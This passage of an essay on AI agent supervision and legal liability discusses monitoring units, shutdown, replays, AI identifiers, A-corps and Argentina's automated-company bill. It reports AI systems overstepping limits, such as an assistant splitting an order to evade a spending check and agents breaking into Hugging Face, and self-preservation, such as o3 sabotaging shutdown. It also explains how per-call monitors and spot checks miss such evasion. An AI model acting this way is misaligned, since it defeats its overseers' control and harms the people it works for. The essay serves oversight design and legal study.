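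## Supervision and legal liability: finding who or what acted

To give the office manager that kind of control, the company first has to decide how much of the assistant's activity to look at together: a single call, a conversation, a deployment (the installation in one office, with its memory, permissions and records) or the model that many deployments share. If the paper supplier sues over an unpaid invoice, a court has to make a similar choice before it can say who placed the order.

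### Calls, conversations, deployments and models

| Unit | What a test can reveal | What the log contains | Effect of stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | A forbidden output | One input and one output | Cancels one step |
| Conversation | A plan that runs over several steps | Everything since the conversation began | Ends one task, until the next alert starts another |
| Deployment | A bad combination of model, memory, permissions and checks | Every conversation, order and note in one office | Stops purchasing in that office |
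| Model | A disposition that appears in many offices | Whatever records the provider keeps across customers | Stops purchasing in all forty offices |

On Thursday the scaffold returned the result of each tool request to the model as a new input, so the blocked 900-euro order and the two 450-euro orders came from three separate calls. The spending check applied to each order separately. If the limit is $L$ per order, an assistant can spend up to $nL$ in $n$ orders without triggering such a check.

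A monitor that checks each call separately could still have noticed the evasion if it read the whole input. The software resends the conversation with each call, so the input to the last call contained both the blocked request and the first 450-euro order. But the monitor would have missed the breach if the second order had come from a separate alert a week later, because the new conversation would contain nothing about the first order unless the memory file recorded it. Without such a record, only a ledger for the whole deployment would connect the two orders.

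Spot checks have the same problem. If a reviewer picks a tenth of all orders at random, the chance that the sample includes both halves of Thursday's split is about 1 in 100. If the reviewer instead picks a tenth of the conversations and reads each one in full, the chance is 1 in 10, for roughly the same amount of reading.

Some patterns are visible only across customers. If each of the forty assistants splits one order a year, each manager finds one odd pair of invoices, while the provider could find forty and recognise a pattern. But the provider may not know any office's budget, and customers may not want it reading their purchasing records. A workable rule is to check each requirement at the smallest unit that contains all the facts it depends on. A ban on ordering fireworks can be checked within a single call. Checking a monthly budget requires the deployment's records, and a tendency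 to evade checks is easiest to detect by testing the model.

### Stopping an assistant that is already idle

By Friday the manager has no running process to halt, so stopping the assistant means making sure that nothing calls it again or that a call can do no harm.

The manager should first withdraw the assistant's permissions, such as the supplier password and the authority to pay, because this works even if somebody has overlooked a trigger. The manager should then disable the triggers: the stock alert, any timers, any queued messages, and any reminders the assistant set for itself. The operator of MJ Rathbun had told that agent to create its own reminders, so closing the chat window would not have stopped it. The manager should also move the memory file out of the assistant's reach, because a new model that reads it will take up the old instruction. The manager should keep a copy, since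 deleting the file would destroy evidence. These steps do not cancel an order that the supplier has already accepted.

An AI system that acts only when prompted cannot resist shutdown while it is idle, which helps its supervisor. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes tests by the safety organisation Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. o3 resisted less when it was told to let "the machine" shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when the prompt added that this was their only copy and would never run again. The paper takes this as a sign that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies, although the added sentence may only have made shutdown sound more important.

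All of that resistance took place while the model was running. A supervisor can withdraw an idle assistant's permissions without messaging it, so the assistant has no call in which to object. But the model could have prepared for this during an earlier call by setting a reminder or copying a file elsewhere. The supervisor should therefore list what to switch off from the scaffold's records rather than by asking the model.

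### Replaying the order under changed conditions

A supervisor can save the exact input to Thursday's run, including the memory file, the tool results and the settings. Anyone with access to the same model can then rerun the episode with one thing changed, as the UK AI Security Institute did after the Mythos 5 incident. Nobody can do this with a human buyer, because the buyer would remember the first episode.

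Suppose the company replays Thursday twenty times under each of four conditions, with a simulated supplier, and gets these results.

| Change to Thursday's run | Runs that split the order |
|---|---|
| None | 18 of 20 |
| Monday's model in place of the newer one | 3 of 20 |
| Budget note reworded to mention the total of all orders | 16 of 20 |
| Month's spending so far shown to the model | 4 of 20 |

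The replays showed that replacing the model made a large difference, which the provider needs to explain. Clearer wording made little or none, which counts in the manager's favour. The firm that supplied the scaffold could have prevented most of the splits by displaying the running total. But the replays can't divide the blame into percentages, because either of two changes would usually have been enough to prevent a split. They also can't establish who had a duty to prevent the splits. If the provider had warned its customers to retest everything after the replacement, the company might be at fault.

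Replays need records that companies often don't keep. The provider may have deleted the old model, or the scaffold may overwrite the memory file every night. Lawyers at Jones Walker, writing on Mondaq, advise companies to preserve evidence of permissions, approval steps, monitoring and the configuration at the time of the act. They add that a company may need these records to show that it had the controls it claims.

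### What an identifier would name

Arbel and colleagues open with a hypothetical case set in 2030. A user accepts an offer to speed up a home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on GPT-7 and works with some small Qwen models and an Alexa device. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The logs show that something called "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the route, but nobody claims it, and the Qwen models no longer exist.

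A name that a program gives itself proves very little, because any program can send the same text. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues propose that each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, have an identifier that leads to information about the system behind it. An aircraft's registration similarly identifies one aircraft, and investigators can use it to find others of the same type.

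A session identifier would help a reviewer find the log of Thursday's run, but Monday's conversation would have a different one. To connect the two, the reviewer would need an identifier for something larger than a session.

| Identifier | What it names | What it would help someone find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The weights that did the computing | Which other offices may have the same problem |
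| Session identifier | One conversation | What the model read and did on Thursday |
| Deployment account | The model plus scaffold in one office | What the assistant has spent this month |
| Access token | A permission that somebody granted | Whether an order was within the assistant's authority |
| Company registration | A legal person | Whom to bill |

The supplier needs only the last of these to get paid, while a reviewer may need all five. A digital signature makes an identifier hard to forge, but it proves only that somebody used a certain key. If a thief copies the key, or the scaffold lets any model use it, the signature will still be valid, but the name attached to it may mislead.

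### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two purposes an identifier might serve. *Thin identity* ties an AI's act to a human principal, much as banks must know which customer is behind a payment. *Thick identity* identifies the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that the law can reward or penalise it directly.

Many lawyers think thin identity is enough, because only people and companies can pay damages. Arbel and colleagues reply with the example of a Walmart employee who commits murder at work. Holding only Walmart liable would be absurd, since the managers could not have known about the plan and the employee could have chosen not to kill. They argue that AI agents also make decisions that no human reviews, in pursuit of goals that no human fully chose, so the law needs a way to influence the agents as well as their owners. For this purpose, it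 is enough that the agents change course when the consequences of an action change, whether or not they are conscious.

Penalties work only if they fall on the right unit. Suppose Anna always gets the blame for what her twin Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. If each twin is satisfied whenever either of them succeeds, Anna will willingly take the punishment while Betty carries on, and the law has to treat the two as one. Similarly, a penalty on the purchasing assistant in one of the forty offices could deter the assistants in the others only if what happens to it matters to their goals.

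The comparison with the employee fits some AI agents better than others. An employee still exists after the crime, knows what he did and fears prison. Thursday's run ended before anyone saw an invoice. The company could have prevented the breach cheaply by adding up the month's orders, so thin identity seems to be enough here. The argument for thick identity is stronger for an agent that works for months on a loosely defined task, if watching it closely would cost more than the work is worth.

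### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, to supply both kinds of identity. Humans would own the company and AI systems would run it. Like other companies, it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and a change of ownership would take effect only once a public register recorded it.

Every act of an A-corp would need a digital certificate. The owner gives a private key to an AI manager, which can use it to do anything the A-corp may legally do. The manager can also issue, and later revoke, tokens that give other AIs narrower powers, such as spending up to 100 dollars. A bank or supplier checks the signature and the limits before it accepts an order. It doesn't have to know whether the same AI presented the token yesterday. If something goes wrong, investigators can trace the act from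 the token to the key, then to the A-corp and its owners. The A-corp could not avoid a bill by pleading that a subordinate AI had exceeded its authority, because the law would not recognise any separate actor below the A-corp.

This suits prompted systems, because an A-corp would still own its money and owe its debts on days when none of its AIs ran. If the purchasing assistant worked inside an A-corp, with a token that limited its total spending to 500 euros a month, Thursday's second order would fail whichever model placed it. However, the order would fail because of the token's limit, and a company payment card with a monthly limit can already block such an order today.

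The more ambitious claim is that A-corps would turn into agents with coherent goals without anyone designing them that way. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI agents need resources to achieve their goals, above all computing power.
2. A-corps hold these resources, and whichever AI has the key controls them.
3. An AI manager that gives broad powers to an AI with different goals may lose the resources.
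4. So it will share broad powers only with AIs that have the same goals, and will keep checking the others.
5. A-corps that manage this badly waste their money and close.
6. So the A-corps that last will each pursue a coherent set of goals, and will avoid harms that would cost them damages.

### Would A-corps develop coherent goals?

Steps three and four depend on how far ahead the manager's goals reach. Let $g$ be what breaking a rule gains for the goal of the present run, $p$ the chance of a penalty, $F$ its size, and $w$ how much each euro lost sets that goal back. The penalty deters the breach if

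$$p\,F\,w>g .$$

If an agent's goal is to get paper this week, a fine next spring does not set that goal back, so $w$ is zero and no fine is large enough to deter it. A manager with a goal for the whole year has a larger $w$. Arbel and colleagues say that sanctions can work on an agent that doesn't fear them, as long as it can recognise that it will fail without resources. That is true only if the agent will still need the resources when the penalty arrives, so the incentive half of the argument assumes some of the lasting goals that A-corps are supposed to produce.

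An instruction in the prompt to protect the A-corp's funds could supply the missing concern. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models adjust their behaviour to changing legal payoffs. A model that does this because of its instructions may be playing a role, but that could be enough for deterrence. Deterrence would then depend heavily on who writes the instructions and on whether each new model follows them as well as the last one did.

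Step five, on selection, does not depend on any AI's foresight. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib write in their June 2026 summary, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), that the surviving A-corps will be, "by definition", those that cohered around stable goals. But a company survives by taking in more money than it spends, and many companies do so even though their departments disagree. An owner can also keep a failing A-corp alive, as the OpenLife researchers did when they began paying their agents a basic income. An A-corp that hides its breaches well may survive as easily as one that commits none. And if providers replace models every few months, selection has little time to work on any one model. Mainly the files and permissions remain, and a new model may use them quite differently.

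So the argument suggests that coherent A-corps are likely in the cases most like ordinary business, where the company has a long-term goal, real competition and owners who refuse to bail it out. It gives less reason to expect coherence from a small office assistant that somebody else pays for.

Arbel and colleagues reject the objection that limited liability would let owners escape responsibility. They argue that owners could still lose their stake, and that courts could hold them liable for more if an A-corp had too little capital or served as a cover for fraud. Lawmakers could remove the limit if it proved too lenient. The law professor Lynn LoPucki has called for a ban on businesses run by algorithms, which he expects to be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues respond that registration and audit trails would make crime easier to trace, and that governments could deal with lax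 foreign jurisdictions by controlling access to American markets and computing power. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warns that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial and political systems. Arbel and colleagues reply on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registered names and revocable credentials would make them easier to control.

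### Cheap companies and shared defects

Another objection is that owners might create thousands of A-corps. Arbel and colleagues expect registration fees and capital requirements to discourage this. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank is less confident, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split a business among many of them and weaken any capital requirement that applies to each one separately.

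Suppose a business with 50,000 euros of capital causes a loss of 40,000. It can pay in full. If the owner had split the business into ten companies with 5,000 euros each, the company that caused the loss could pay only an eighth of the loss, and the other nine would keep their money.

Zucca's second point is that if forty A-corps run on one model, a single defect can cause losses in all of them at once. Insurance works well when accidents are independent, because the premiums of those who had no accident pay for those who did. The model's developer is best placed to prevent such a defect but, under current rules, bears only a small part of the harm. Zucca compares this to securitisation, in which a lender sells on the risk of its loans. The lender must keep at least 5 per cent of that risk, whereas Zucca calculates that a model's developer would have to keep nearly all the losses that its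 customers can't pay.

Ordinary solvency rules would not solve the problem. Insurance regulation uses a 99.5 per cent standard, so a company may need only enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If a shared failure has a 0.4 per cent chance of happening each year, the company can meet the standard without holding capital for it, and gets no reward under the rules for preventing it.

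This objection is conditional, since Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities could work under certain rules. The law would have to add together the liabilities of entities under common control, make developers liable for defects in their models, require developers to hold capital to cover that liability, and judge capital rules by the incentives they create. Thick identity is little help with a shared defect, because even an A-corp with perfectly coherent goals can run on a faulty model.

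### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government has already proposed something similar. At the start of June 2026, it formally sent the Senate a bill to replace the country's 1972 companies law. Article 14, as quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, would create the "automated company", which pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. Such a company would have to include "Automatizada" in its name and would be liable with its own assets for damage that its systems caused.

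iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados operadas por inteligencia artificial* explains that the company would have the rights, duties and property, and the AI would not become a legal person, though the bill's original text allowed AI agents to sit on the company's board. Infobae's *Bullrich anunció cambios a la iniciativa de Sturzenegger sobre Sociedades* (2026) reports that Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told senators that such a company would keep all the obligations of an ordinary stock company.

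Critics mainly doubted that victims would be compensated. Infobae's opinion piece *Nueva ley de sociedades comerciales* (2026) pointed out that an automated company might own nothing but its computers. Arbel and his co-authors approved of making the company liable but called the naming rule "a label, not a leash". They argued that without registries, keys or disclosure of owners, a victim may be unable to tell which company's agents did the damage.

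In August the government conceded on human involvement when Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that automated companies would need somebody responsible. La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado* quotes a version in which the board would include at least one "persona jurídica" competent to control automated systems. That term normally means a company or other organisation, so this wording alone could let one company answer for another. El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*, however, reports that the new text would require identifiable humans. According to C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas*, the promised changes had still not appeared in September, when more than thirty organisations asked the Senate to drop Article 14.

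The bill has not become law. The companies regulator has put some of the bill's other parts into effect by resolution, such as simpler registration and the use of crypto-assets as capital, according to Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* (2026). In late November, La Nación's *Con el proyecto por Malvinas como eje principal* said the companies bill would probably be on the agenda for Congress's December special session. The final list of eleven items in El Día Online's *Sesiones extraordinarias en diciembre* does not include it. Congress can take up only listed matters in such a session, so the bill will have to wait unless the government adds it.

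### Liability without an AI person

Most existing law can be applied without deciding whether an AI system is an agent. "AI agent" is a misleading legal term. In an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), Adrian McCullagh argues that AI systems cannot be agents in the common-law sense because, without legal personality, they can't consent to act for anybody, hold property or bear responsibility.

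Contracts can still bind the company that uses such a system. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, automated systems can form a contract even if no individual reviewed their actions. A supplier who received Thursday's two orders through the company's normal account would ordinarily bill the company, and nobody would need to decide whether Monday's assistant still existed.

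After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt bought Air Canada tickets because the airline's chatbot had wrongly said that he could get a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay. The tribunal did not need to decide whether the chatbot persisted between conversations, because the airline was responsible for everything on its website. According to Mondaq, the case has limited weight elsewhere because it was a simple consumer dispute and does not bind American courts.

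California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, bars a related defence. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defeat a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but can still dispute causation, foreseeability and fault. If the office sued the model's provider in California, the provider could not defend itself by saying that the model chose to split the order, but it could argue that the company's weak spending check was to blame.

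Mondaq describes a more general account by Daniel Gervais and John Nay. They separate *status* (whether something is a legal person) from *attribution* (how the law assigns intent and responsibility) and *governance* (liability rules, regulation and insurance). Courts already attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds of their own. They can likewise treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, making the AI what Gervais and Nay call "the means of attribution, not its target", while holding a person or company responsible.

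They suggest five factors for deciding when to do this. The split order scores high on the first two, autonomy and persistence towards a goal, as it did on Boddy and Joseph's similar measure of agency. The third, whether the system encouraged people to rely on it, hardly applies to a stock alert. The fourth, opacity, depends on whether the company kept enough records for a replay. The fifth, the setting, matters little because buying paper is not dangerous. Courts have not adopted these factors as a test.

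This approach can't fully avoid the question of unity. A judge won't find persistence in a single 450-euro order and has to look at the conversation or the deployment to find any. But the judge can use whichever record is relevant to the claim without concluding that the record belongs to one lasting agent.

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI, animals and features of the environment. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, House Bill 469, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property or running companies. A ban on AI personhood alone might not stop an A-corp, because the legal person would be a company with human owners. Ordinary company law may be the bigger obstacle. Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware, for instance, requires directors to be natural persons.

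### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose to classify AI systems the way medieval English law classified animals. They look only at how risky a system is and whether someone can answer for it, according to Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026).

| | Somebody can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
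|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | "Pomeranian": a city's information chatbot | "Fox": an open model that thousands of people have modified |
| Higher risk | "Pit bull": a system that prioritises emergency patients | "Wolf": a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

New York City is responsible for its MyCity chatbot in the way an owner is responsible for a Pomeranian. The chatbot told business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. No one at City Hall wrote those answers, but the city had deployed the chatbot and remained responsible for correcting it and compensating anyone it harmed. Whoever deploys the purchasing assistant is responsible for it in the same way.

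The classification does not specify how many agents there are, so it is easy to apply to a swarm or an idle system. The distinction between a pit bull and a wolf is less clear. Farrar's closest real example of a wolf is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a security test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They had escaped their developer's control, but everyone knew who the developer was. A system can therefore be a wolf in terms of control and still have an owner who can be sued.

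### When nobody can be found

In a paper presented in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, Shruti Rajagopalan sorts deployments by whether the people behind them can be found. One firm may both build and deploy the agent, two known parties may split those roles, or there may be no identifiable developer or deployer. She tests five kinds of liability rule and finds that all of them fail in the last case because there is no one to hold responsible. Making the AI a legal person would not help, because the victim could name it in a lawsuit but would find no representative, no assets and no way to make the activity stop.

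Law has recognised nonhuman persons, including Roman associations, Hindu idols and rivers, for two thousand years. Rajagopalan points out that each had human officeholders whom a court could question, punish or replace. Her remedy for AI systems borrows from the rules for ships, aircraft and driverless cars, and has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the system's life, and suspension.

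The purchasing assistant has a known deployer and known suppliers, so these layers would add little beyond better records. The case would be harder if a stranger had broken in and placed the orders. McCullagh's analysis suggests that the company or the provider would then normally be liable only if its own conduct, such as poor security, had contributed to the risk. McCullagh thinks this leaves some victims with no remedy and suggests strict liability or compulsory insurance. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can count a security weakness as a defect. But it compensates only individuals, for injury and certain kinds of damage, so an office could not use it to claim for unwanted paper.

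MJ Rathbun is much closer to Rajagopalan's hardest case, because its operator was anonymous and its models changed. If the agent had needed a registration number to use GitHub, Scott Shambaugh could have asked the registry to trace the operator and suspend the agent, without first finding out which model had written the attack on him.
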